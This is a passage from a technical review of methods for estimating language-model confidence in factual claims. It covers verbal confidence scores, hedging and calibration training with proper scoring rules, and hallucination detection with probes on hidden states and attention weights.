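*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) included the surrounding text both when measuring P(True) and when asking the model for a confidence number after it had answered, so that pronouns in the claim would be clear. The input then also includes everything the model wrote after the claim, including any errors.

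P(True) can take any value between 0 and 1, but computing it requires access to token probabilities. A confidence score that the model writes out as a number does not require this access, though some papers call that score P(True) too. Hedging differs more from the other methods because the hedge usually replaces the claim. For example, "I am not sure how many Grammy Awards she has won" gives no number of awards to check, so AUROC does not apply and studies of hedging need other measures.

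### Results without training

In the LoVeC tests, GPT-4o compared each sentence with web pages or Wikipedia and graded its accuracy from 0 to 10. Zhang and colleagues then computed the rank correlation between these grades and the confidence scores, which is 1 if both put the sentences in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. For biographies written by Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.17 for P(True) and 0.11 for a confidence score requested afterwards, so both methods are close to useless for choosing which sentences to check.

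Newer models do better on questions with a single answer, although they still vary a lot. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on nine benchmarks, with one confidence score per task. On a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.22 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. AUROC, which measures how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, improved much less, at 0.64, 0.66 and 0.70 respectively.

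The most recent evidence on scores for individual claims comes from Meyer, Rossi and colleagues' *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (September 2026). They had DeepSeek Flash write five atomic claims about each of 20 people from the FActScore list, with a confidence for every claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then labelled the claims using the person's Wikipedia article, without seeing the confidence scores.

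The article supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five, and did not settle the other 12. The average confidence was 0.92 for supported claims and 0.83 for contradicted ones, and the AUROC was 0.88. One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.90.

The AUROC of 0.88 rests on so few false claims that moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change it by 0.2. A model that is free to choose any five facts about a person can also stick to the safest ones, which it could not do in a biography of thirty claims. Sonnet originally labeled 20 claims as contradicted, but Meyer and colleagues overturned 15 of those labels by hand. They did not recheck the supported claims this way, so some of those labels may still be wrong.

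The same study tested whether the wording of the request affects the stated confidence, using short answers to 99 trivia questions instead of the biography claims. The models first gave a confidence for each finished answer. A second prompt asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was correct. A third asked for the probability that it was incorrect, which Meyer and colleagues subtracted from one. Although these requests are logically equivalent, the scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

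For DeepSeek, the first rewording raised AUROC from 0.92 to 0.94. For Sonnet, the two rewordings lowered it from 0.96 to 0.93 and 0.91. With only nine wrong answers from DeepSeek and eight from Sonnet, these differences could easily be due to chance. Some of Sonnet's changes may also be random variation, because its service did not allow a fixed temperature. DeepSeek ran at temperature 0, so the wording is the more likely cause of its change. Anyone who sets a threshold using one prompt should therefore keep using that prompt.

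### High, round numbers

A model that answers "90%" for almost every claim gives a reader little to work with. Suppose it assigns 0.9 to 16 of the 17 Madonna claims and 0.6 to the false Emmy claim. The Emmy claim ranks below all 15 true claims, but the false Grammy claim ties with all of them. Since ties count half, the AUROC is (15 + 7.5)/30, or 0.75. More generally, if a share *t* of the true–false pairs tie and the score orders the rest correctly with probability *a*, then

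AUROC = (1 − *t*)*a* + *t*/2

The ranking gets worse when true and false claims share a score. High scores alone do not harm it, as the overconfident scores in the first section showed. Ties are more likely on coarse scales, and LoVeC's has only 11 values. They also limit how a reader can use the scores, because someone with time to check four Madonna claims would have to pick three of them at random.

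Some clustering comes from training. In one experiment described below, about 95% of the scores ended up above 0.9. P(True) largely avoids exact ties because it is a token probability, but these probabilities can also cluster near 1.

### Why a scoring rule can reward honest numbers

Training can reward a model for how well its stated confidence matches the facts. The choice of reward matters. Suppose that 30% of claims like "She has won 20 Grammy Awards" are true, and that the model states a confidence *p*. The Brier score squares the gap between *p* and the outcome, so the average penalty is

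0.3(1 − *p*)² + 0.7*p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.3)²

This is smallest at *p* = 0.3, the honest answer. The table compares it with the logarithmic penalty (−log *p* for a true claim and −log(1 − *p*) for a false one) and with the absolute difference between *p* and the outcome.

| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Average log penalty | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |
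| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

The Brier and log penalties are proper scoring rules, so a model gets the best average result by stating the true probability. The plain distance between stated confidence and outcome lacks this property. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true, the average distance is smallest when the model states 0, so this penalty would teach the model to treat the claim as impossible. The log penalty punishes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier penalty does.

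### Training a model to hedge

*LoGU* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained models without a numerical reward to hedge. The researchers collected a model's answers, had GPT-4o split them into claims and check these against retrieved passages, and built two altered versions of each answer. The good version replaces false claims with hedges and keeps the true ones, while the bad version hedges true claims and keeps the false ones. For the Madonna answer, the good version would express doubt about the Grammy count, while the bad one might express doubt about her birthplace and still give her 20 Grammys.

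Training has two stages. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to reproduce the good versions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of answers, with the good version ranked above the original and the original above the bad version. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*))])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the model from the first stage, and σ is the logistic function. The parameter β controls how much the two models can differ. The loss falls as *w* becomes more likely relative to *l*.

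On biographies by Mistral 7B, the share of supported claims among those stated without a hedge rose from 39% to 65%, and the average number of false claims fell from 27.9 to 6.5. The biographies contained only 6.3 hedges on average, so the model left out most of the false claims instead of hedging them. They also shrank from about 400 tokens to 256, and true claims fell from 17.7 to 12.3. Accuracy therefore improved largely because the model wrote less. On two other question sets, the answers did not get shorter, and accuracy improved less.

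Human raters found the answers most helpful when the model was trained to hedge about 20% of its claims. At 60%, both helpfulness and fluency fell.

### Training a model to state numbers

LoVeC trains a model to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A sentence that mixes true and false claims, like the one about Madonna's awards, gets a single score. One version uses DPO on pairs of texts that have the same sentences but different scores. The preferred text has the fact-checker's grades as its scores, and the rejected text has random wrong scores.

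The other version uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is based on the log penalty. With the stated confidence *c* and the fact-checker's grade *f* both divided by 10, a sentence earns more as

*f* log *c* + (1 − *f*) log(1 − *c*)

gets closer to zero. A frozen copy of the model does the grading, with search results as evidence. Zhang and colleagues also add a small bonus for accurate sentences and raise the reward to the power 1.5. Strictly speaking, this stretched reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. For a sentence with an 88% chance of being true, the best confidence to state becomes about 0.90, which hardly matters on a scale of whole tenths.

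The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The training and test data came from separate parts of WildHallu, a set of subjects that people asked chatbots about. The biographies test whether the training transfers. The trained models scored fixed texts, and the calibration error is a version of ECE for graded labels.

| Method | Rank correlation, WildHallu | Rank correlation, biographies | Calibration error, WildHallu | Calibration error, biographies |
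|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), untrained | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Number afterwards, untrained | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| LoVeC, supervised only | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| LoVeC, GRPO | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| LoVeC, DPO | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Supervised training produced most of the improvement in ranking, but calibration on biographies stayed as poor as before until the reward and preference stages fixed it. Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards based on squared error and plain distance, which helped, but less than the log reward.

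*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CURE, a method in which the model states its confidence in atomic claims rather than whole sentences. The model first reasons about the question, then lists claims with a confidence between 0 and 1, such as "Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards: 0.3". It drops the claims whose confidence is below a chosen threshold and writes the answer from the rest. Because the model lists its own claims, no separate program has to extract them.

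Training runs in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the format, using examples whose confidence scores another model has corrected after a fact check. A round of GRPO then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning.
2. DPO compares two versions of the same list of claims, one with the original confidence scores and one with corrected scores.
3. GRPO improves the claims themselves. A true claim earns 0.4 and a false one costs 0.6, so adding a claim pays off only if its chance of being true exceeds 60%. This stage does not apply the reward to the confidence scores, which protects what the model learned in stage 2.

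For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.67 on FactBench, from 0.66 to 0.67 on LongFact, and from 0.62 to 0.68 on biographies between the supervised fine-tuning in stage 1 and the end of stage 3. The original model, with confidence taken from its token probabilities, had 0.54, 0.59 and 0.69, so CURE did not improve on it for biographies. The share of true claims in biographies rose from 46% in the original model to 66%. The AUROC figures are still modest, and they reflect changes in both the claims and the confidence scores, because the model writes different claims after each stage.

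Liu and Wang also tried a simpler design with one reward for both accuracy and the Brier score. This was the experiment in which about 95% of the confidence scores rose above 0.9, and AUROC on FactBench stayed between 0.61 and 0.62. The model became overconfident even though the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, partly because of the size of the rewards. By the end, 84% of the claims were true. Stating 0.95 for every claim instead of 0.84 reduces the reward by only (0.95 − 0.84)², or 0.012 points per claim, while replacing a false claim with a true one adds at least a full point.

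GRPO also compares whole answers that contain different claims, so differences in accuracy mask differences in calibration. Using GRPO for calibration alone did not help either, with an AUROC of 0.60, while DPO on identical claims reached 0.65. A proper scoring rule gives the highest expected score for stating true confidence, but the training method still has to detect differences in calibration.

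### Do models hedge about what they do not know?

Two models that write different biographies will hedge about different things, which makes the models hard to compare. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tells the model which facts to cover. For a film, the prompt might ask for its director, cast, release date and awards. The benchmark has about 4,000 such questions on people, companies, films, diseases and astronomical objects. Each fact also has a matching short question, and the correct answers come from Wikidata.

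One study tests whether a model knows a fact by asking it the same short question five times. The fact counts as unknown if all five answers are wrong, and as known otherwise. The study then asks for the long answer, tells the model to express uncertainty about anything it is unsure of, and labels each fact as correct, incorrect or hedged.

All ten models, which date from 2024 or earlier, hedged on at most 6% of the unknown facts in their long answers and usually stated something false instead. Their hedging was barely related to whether a fact was known. The published rates imply that Llama-3-8B hedged on 1.1% of unknown facts and 1.0% of known ones, and GPT-4 on 6% of unknown facts and about 7% of known ones.

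The next table shows how Llama-3-8B's results change with better prompts or training. The third column is derived from the other rates Yang and colleagues report. In the last two rows, "long answers" refers to training with the LoGU procedure.

| Method | Unknown facts hedged | Known facts hedged | Known facts stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1.1% | 1.0% | 81.6% |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 12.5% | 4.4% | 75.8% |
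| Training on long and short answers | 34.2% | 16.7% | 65.7% |
| Training on long answers | 40.7% | 17.2% | 57.6% |

Training makes hedges much more common, and the trained model hedges on unknown facts more than twice as often as on known ones. But putting ten examples in the prompt gives a slightly better ratio with far fewer hedges. Training on long answers also lowers the share of known facts the model states correctly by 24 percentage points. If correct statements of known facts and hedges on unknown ones both count as successes, the success rate hardly changes, from 50.7% to 51.1%.

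The test is somewhat strict about hedging. A fact that the model gets right once in five tries counts as known, although a hedge would be reasonable there.

### Does the number only imitate confident prose?

People who write encyclopaedia articles seldom express doubt, and a model that learned from such text might produce "9 out of 10" because it fits the tone. The UNCLE results for untrained models support this objection, as does a detail from LoVeC. After a false sentence about a program called MiniGPT4, the supervised version gave 0 as its most likely score and 10 as the next most likely, as if the scores were strings of characters. The GRPO version's most likely scores were 2, 3, 4 and 5, in that order. This is only one example, but it suggests that copying scored text does not by itself teach a model what the scale means.

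However, imitation alone could hardly explain how well untrained models rank short answers. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence scores that DeepSeek and Sonnet gave with their trivia answers had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94.

Research on models' internals supports a position in between. *Confidence Comes from Experience*, by Zhang and colleagues, summarizes several 2026 studies by Dharshan Kumaran and co-authors, which found that a model computes its stated confidence instead of simply reading it off the token probabilities, and that models use an internal confidence signal when deciding whether to answer. But the stated number follows the model's commitment to its answer more closely than it follows correctness. A model that has firmly settled on 20 Grammys would then report high confidence in that number even if it is wrong.

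### Does training teach topics instead of claims?

A proper scoring rule rewards any information that predicts truth, including the subject of the question. Suppose 90% of a model's claims about famous singers are true, and 40% of its claims about obscure ones. If the model states a confidence of 0.9 for every claim in the first group and 0.4 for every claim in the second, it is perfectly calibrated. With equal numbers of claims in each group, its AUROC is 0.77, higher than any that CURE achieved, even though all the claims within a single biography have the same score.

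LoVeC and CURE report their main results as one number per test set, which does not separate the two kinds of skill. The training pairs partly discourage a model from learning only topics, because they keep the claims fixed and reward different scores for true and false claims in the same answer.

Yang and colleagues tested this more directly in LoGU by training Llama-3-8B on data built from Mistral's mistakes instead of its own. If training taught the model to recognize gaps in its own knowledge, this change should have made its hedges much less accurate. After DPO, the share of hedges that fell on facts the model got wrong was only two to three percentage points lower than with its own data on each of the three question sets. Much of what the model learned was apparently about which facts are hard for models in general, such as dates, which accounted for 39% of the well-placed hedges in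 its biographies after training on its own data. Still, a rule such as "be careful with dates" helps to distinguish claims within a biography, which a rule about topics cannot do.

The best evidence that stated confidence reflects more than question difficulty comes from untrained models and whole tasks. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang and colleagues measured each question's difficulty by how many of the other three models answered it correctly, then compared only questions with the same count. Stated confidence still had an AUROC of about 0.74. This measure has only four levels, so difficulty still varies somewhat within each level.

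## Confidence read from hidden states and attention

When a model is asked whether its answer is accurate, its reply leaves out much of the relevant information in its hidden states. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked two Llama 3 models whether sentences from their own long answers contained a hallucination. The replies had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68, and training the models to reply correctly barely helped. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the hidden states, did much better on long answers. A probe needs labelled training examples, but once trained it scores text without sampling more answers or consulting outside sources.

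### From one hidden state to a claim score

SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) trains a small neural network on a model's hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the first methods of this kind. Azaria and Mitchell fed the model ready-made statements instead of letting it write its own. Shelmanov and colleagues object that such statements may differ from the errors a model makes by itself.

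The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in a token's hidden state *h* by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and uses the logistic function σ to turn the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, and training had produced the weights 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 and the constant −0.5. The weighted sum plus the constant is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65. This is the probability of an error, so the confidence is 0.35. A real hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the probe has 4,097 parameters, one weight for each number plus the constant.

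A claim covers several tokens, so their scores need combining. Shelmanov and colleagues' version of SAPLMA averages them, while Obeso and colleagues take the highest error probability. The choice can reverse a ranking, as these invented scores show:

| Claim | True? | Error probabilities | Confidence, average | Confidence, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has won 20 Grammy Awards. | No | "won" 0.05, "20" 0.80, "Grammy" 0.15, "Awards" 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
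| Her birthplace is Bay City, Michigan. | Yes | "Bay" 0.30, "City" 0.30, "Michigan" 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Averaging token scores across a claim obscures the high score of a wrong number because the other words score low, much as the geometric mean does with token probabilities. Taking the maximum keeps that high score, but a single stray high score can then cause a true claim to be marked false, and a longer claim has more tokens that might produce one.

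### Labelling names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on entities such as names, dates, quantities and citations. An entity occupies a fixed run of tokens in the answer, so they didn't have to match rewritten claims to words. A probe can also score an entity as soon as the model has written it.

To collect errors, they used the 2,280 fact-seeking prompts in LongFact and a new set about ten times as large, LongFact++. Most of the new prompts cover 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, with 20 questions on each. The others ask for biographies, research summaries with references, or the facts behind landmark court cases. Each prompt ends with a request for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, which gives the model many chances to make some up.

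Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". An entity had to be correct in context, so a real date attached to the wrong event counted as an error. Obeso and colleagues also counted "insufficient information" as an error, and discarded any entity Claude had listed that did not appear word for word in the answer. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them.

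The probes for the two Llama models were trained on about 25,000 answers from five models, including some short answers to trivia questions. Each probe reads the hidden state 95% of the way through the network, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

### A loss for errors that sit in one token

An annotated entity is often longer than the error in it. If the label covers "20 Grammy Awards", only "20" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two penalties:

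loss = (1 − ω) × Σ *a*ᵢ*L*(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + ω × Σ *L*(*y*ₛ, max *p*ᵢ)

*L* is the log penalty from the previous section, −log *p* for an error and −log(1 − *p*) otherwise. The left-hand sum runs over every token *i* in the answer, and any token outside an entity counts as correct. Tokens outside entities far outnumber those inside, so each token inside an entity gets a weight *a*ᵢ of 10. The right-hand sum runs over the entities *s* and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

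With the scores from the table, the three tokens of "20 Grammy Awards" have penalties of 0.22, 1.90 and 2.53. A token-by-token loss would mostly train the probe to flag "Grammy" and "Awards". A loss that uses only the entity's maximum score gives a penalty of 0.22, because the probe has already detected the error. For a correct entity, this loss trains the probe to keep every token's score low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns first from all the tokens and then mainly from the most informative one in each entity.

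### Results for Llama-3.3-70B

The table gives AUROC for answers by Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is for a probe trained together with changes to the model, as explained below.

| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
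| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On LongFact, the linear probe puts about one pair in eight in the wrong order, compared with two in seven for semantic entropy. At a threshold that flags 10% of the correct entities, the linear probe catches 65% of the errors, the adapter version 72% and semantic entropy 39%. The probes did as well on the medical questions, which were not in the training data, as on LongFact.

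The semantic entropy in this comparison is a fairly weak version. It samples ten short continuations of the text before an entity and measures how much their meanings vary. Farquhar and colleagues found that such continuations often change the subject. The probes' lead of 0.16 and 0.19 is therefore over this version only, not over resampling in general. The comparison leaves out, for example, agreement across whole answers.

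The TriviaQA test is easier than ordinary use because it keeps only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. The MATH result is more surprising because the training labels covered no mathematical reasoning. However, a solution has no separate entities to score, so Obeso and colleagues used the highest score in the whole text. Longer solutions have more chances of a high score and may also be wrong more often, so length could explain part of the result.

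A probe that runs as the model writes can also stop an answer at the first suspicious token. Obeso and colleagues tried this on short factual questions and replaced the stopped answers with "I don't know". With a threshold of 0.5, Llama-3.3-70B correctly answered 50% of the questions it attempted, up from 28%, but it attempted only 19% of the questions, down from 76%. The share of all questions it answered correctly therefore fell from 21% to about 10%.

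### Adapters that change the model

A linear probe reads the hidden states without changing them. The other version also adjusts the network below the probe to make errors easier to detect. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small trainable correction to the model's weight matrices. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but if the correction is the product of a 4,096 by 16 matrix and a 16 by 4,096 matrix, it has only about 131,000 trainable values.

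The adapters also change what the model writes. On Llama-3.1-8B, training them for detection alone lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 71% to 63%. When GPT-4.1 judged the altered model's answers against the original's, it preferred the altered model's in only 36% of comparisons.

To prevent this, Obeso and colleagues add a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. When this penalty makes up half of the loss, MMLU accuracy returns to 71%, the judge prefers the altered model 53% of the time, and AUROC on LongFact is 0.890 instead of 0.894. The adapter results in the table above come from a different and much weaker safeguard, which left MMLU accuracy at 67% and the judge's preference at 34% on Llama-3.1-8B. The KL penalty is clearly the better choice when the same model has to write and check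 the answers.

### Entities and claims

The probe's AUROC of 0.90 is for entities, and its AUROC for claims could differ. One could score the claim about Madonna's Grammys by taking the highest score of any entity in it, but "She does philanthropic work" contains no entity to score. Some claims are also false because they misstate how real things are related. Madonna and the Emmy Award both exist, but the claim that she has won an Emmy is false.

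In practice, Claude sometimes marked a longer phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", when it could not attribute an error to one name. Half of the marked spans in Llama-3.1-8B's answers had five tokens or fewer, and about a tenth had more than 13. The probes can therefore learn something about false relations, but the results do not separate these from invented names. The probes worked about equally well for dates, people, organizations and other common types of entity.

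### Attention weights and token probabilities

Shelmanov and colleagues score atomic claims, and their best classifier does not read hidden states at all. It uses attention weights together with the highest token probabilities at each position. They call it an uncertainty head, or UHead for short, and it works as follows:

1. For each token, collect the weights that every attention head gives to the two tokens before it. Mistral 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this gives 2,048 numbers. Add the logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities.
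2. Compress these numbers with a small network, and add a marker that shows whether the token belongs to the claim.
3. Pass the tokens through a small transformer, a network of the same general type as the language model but with only one or two layers. This lets the result for one token depend on the others.
4. Average the results over the claim's tokens, and let a final network turn the average into a probability that the claim is false.

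The marker lets a shared word count differently in different claims. In the Madonna awards sentence, the transformer processes "won" together with "20" for one claim and with "Emmy" for another.

UHead was trained on 3,300 biographies written by Mistral 7B. GPT-4o split them into about 58,000 claims and judged each one, reasoning at length and then shortening its verdict to one word. Shelmanov and colleagues describe no search step, so the labels seem to rest on what GPT-4o learned in its own training. The language model stayed fixed, so UHead cannot alter what the model writes.

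The table shows PR-AUC for finding false claims in biographies and in seven kinds of text that were not in the training data.

| Subject | Chance | CCP | SAPLMA | UHead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Movies | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
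| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Historical events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.37 |

UHead scores highest on every subject except landmarks, where SAPLMA is ahead by 0.01. Chance levels differ between subjects, so scores are easier to compare as a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score. On biographies, UHead covers (0.66 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29), or 52%, of that distance, and on the other seven subjects it averages 35%. UHead's training on biographies may explain little of this drop, even though classifiers usually do worse outside their training data. CCP, which has no training data, also falls, from 30% to 15%, so the other subjects are apparently harder for any method.

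Training on more subjects did not help much either. When Shelmanov and colleagues added texts on every subject except the one being tested, the largest gain was 0.02, on historical events. However, they added at most 700 texts, compared with 3,300 biographies.

UHead also worked in other languages. After training on English biographies written by Gemma 2 9b, it scored a PR-AUC of 0.58 in Russian, 0.54 in Chinese and 0.44 in German, against chance levels of 0.34, 0.23 and 0.15. CCP scored 0.49, 0.44 and 0.31.

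The table gives CCP a PR-AUC of 0.50 on Mistral 7b's biographies, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.34 that Fadeeva and colleagues reported for CCP on biographies by a Mistral 7b model. The chance level was 0.29 in both cases. The prompts were also similar, but the earlier labels came from FActScore and Wikipedia, while these came from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's labels may be more accurate, or they may be easier to predict from the probabilities a language model assigns.

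### Why hidden states did worse in this test

Shelmanov and colleagues trained the same architecture on different inputs and compared the results on biographies they had set aside for tuning:

| Input to the classifier | PR-AUC |
|---|---|
| Attention weights and token probabilities | 0.642 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.609 |
| The first row plus hidden states | 0.589 |
| Factoscope features | 0.588 |
| Hidden states only | 0.582 |

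A lookback ratio compares an attention head's attention to the prompt with its attention to the text written so far. It condenses the attention weights into one number per head, which seems to lose useful detail, judging by the table. Factoscope combines hidden states with data on how the model's top-ranked tokens change from layer to layer.

Adding hidden states to the best input made the classifier perform worse, even though they contain extra information. Shelmanov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, or learning details of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. A hidden state represents what the text is about, so a classifier with millions of parameters can memorize which topics went with false claims. Overfitting began after one to three passes through the training data with hidden states, but sometimes had not begun after ten with attention weights.

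Most attention heads were not useful on their own, but a few were moderately associated with errors, most strongly through the attention weight on the immediately preceding token. RAUQ, the attention-based score described earlier, relies on the same pattern but picks its heads by a fixed rule. The ablation does not test attention weights alone or probabilities alone, so it does not show how much each contributes.

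Obeso and colleagues' linear probe did as well on medical questions as on LongFact, which suggests that probes on hidden states can still transfer well. Their probe has a few thousand parameters instead of about ten million, so it had less capacity to memorize topics. Its training answers also covered many more subjects, so memorizing topics would have helped it less. The two studies score different units with different measures, so neither shows which kind of input is better overall.

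### Simple probes and nonlinear ones

Han, Band and colleagues (2025) apply probes directly to rewritten claims in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*. Shin (2026) describes the procedure in a set of slides with the same title. A helper model splits the answer into atomic claims. A language model then produces a hidden state for each claim, and a probe turns it into a score. The method uses a fact-checking program only to label the training claims. Han and colleagues report results comparable to those of methods that need many samples.

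Scoring the rewritten claim avoids matching it to tokens in the answer. It also makes the claim's wording important, since the hidden state for "He began his wrestling career" depends on what "he" refers to. The hidden state can come from the language model that wrote the answer or from a smaller one.

A linear probe can only add up separate pieces of evidence, so it cannot represent a rule such as "this number is a warning sign only when that one is high". A multilayer perceptron (MLP) can, because it stacks several layers with a nonlinear step between them. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, trained both kinds of probe on Qwen2.5-7B, using labels published by Obeso and colleagues. Switching from the linear probe to the MLP raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 on LongFact and from 0.83 to 0.92 on TriviaQA, but lowered it from 0.96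 to 0.95 on HealthBench.

Nonlinear probes may well help a little, but this comparison is too unreliable to show it. The AUROC and the accuracy agree to four decimal places in every row, which could hardly happen by chance, so one set is probably a copy of the other. Perplexity has an AUROC of 0.30 on TriviaQA, far worse than guessing, while Obeso and colleagues measured 0.81 and 0.90 for it on their two Llama models. The evaluation also scores tokens instead of entities, so a probe may get part of its score by telling names from ordinary words.

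### From short answers to long ones

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, because each has one correct answer to compare with. Obeso and colleagues found that, for Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on short answers could not replace probes trained on long ones. On LongFact, the short-answer probes' AUROC stayed about 0.10 below that of the long-answer probes, however many short answers they were trained on. On TriviaQA, which has short answers, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 of the short-answer probes.

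One likely reason is that a short answer consists almost entirely of the fact in question. In a long answer, the probe has to find the wrong detail among many correct ones, and the preceding page of text also affects the hidden states. Good results on trivia questions are therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on biographies.

### The generator's doubt or the look of the text

When a model writes "20 Grammy Awards", its hidden states may encode uncertainty about the number, and a probe may detect it. But a probe could also learn that exact counts, page references and details about little-known people are often wrong. It would then flag text that looks invented, regardless of the model's uncertainty about the specific claim.

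One way to test whether a probe detects the writing model's own uncertainty or features of the text is to attach it to a second model that reads the finished answer, since that model has no access to the first one's internal states. Obeso and colleagues ran this test with adapter probes on five models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a model read its own answers. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B also worked about equally well, to within 0.02, whether it was trained on that model's answers or on Llama-3.1-8B's. Most of what the probes detect can therefore be found by other models reading the same text.

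The probes can also draw on facts the reading model has learned, not only on style. A model reading "Madonna has won" predicts what comes next, and if it predicts "seven", "20" will conflict with what it has learned. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, larger readers were better at finding errors in every model's answers, which fits this explanation because larger models have learned more facts. But their adapters also had more parameters, which may explain some of the difference. Answers by small models were the easiest to check. Large models' answers more often include obscure but true facts that a small reader has not learned.

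Part of the signal, however, is about the topic. *FacLens* (2025) probes the hidden states for a question before the model has written any answer, and predicts whether the answer will be false. Such a probe cannot react to an error that does not exist yet, so it would give "seven" and "20" the same score. The patterns it uses are similar across models, so a probe that had learned only which questions are hard would also be expected to succeed with a second reader.

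For their main results, Obeso and colleagues and Shelmanov and colleagues pool entities or claims from many answers, which favours a probe that recognizes difficult topics. Computing AUROC within each answer would remove that advantage. A more direct test would be to change "20" to "seven" in an otherwise identical biography and check whether the probe's score changes.

Test sets can also let a probe succeed for the wrong reason. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.99 on short English answers. In one of its two test sets, the true answers come from the reference list of a trivia quiz, while a small language model wrote all the false ones. A classifier could score well on that set by recognizing whether the language model wrote the answer.

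### An observer smaller than the writer

In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) asked whether a second model can find errors in a text better than the model that wrote it. The task was to locate the token where an error begins. Each classifier used activations from ten selected parts of the network to label every token as the start of an error, the continuation of one, or correct.

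The PR-AUC for the first token of an error was 0.36 when SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, read its own answers, and 0.47 when Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, read the same answers. The chance level was 0.02. Gemma 2 is the more capable model, so its higher score could reflect better knowledge. Gupta and Buscaldi therefore also had SmolLM2 read answers that the much larger Mistral 7B had given to questions about supplied documents, a test with a chance level of 0.005.

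| Classifier | Mistral reads its own answers | SmolLM2 reads them |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, one token at a time | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| BiLSTM | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| BiLSTM with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| BiLSTM with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |

A BiLSTM is a network that reads the tokens in both directions, and BERT is an older language model, used here to process the activations. A conditional random field (CRF) rules out impossible sequences of labels, such as one that marks an error as continuing when it never began. The smaller observer performs better only with a CRF, and performs worse when the classifier treats tokens separately.

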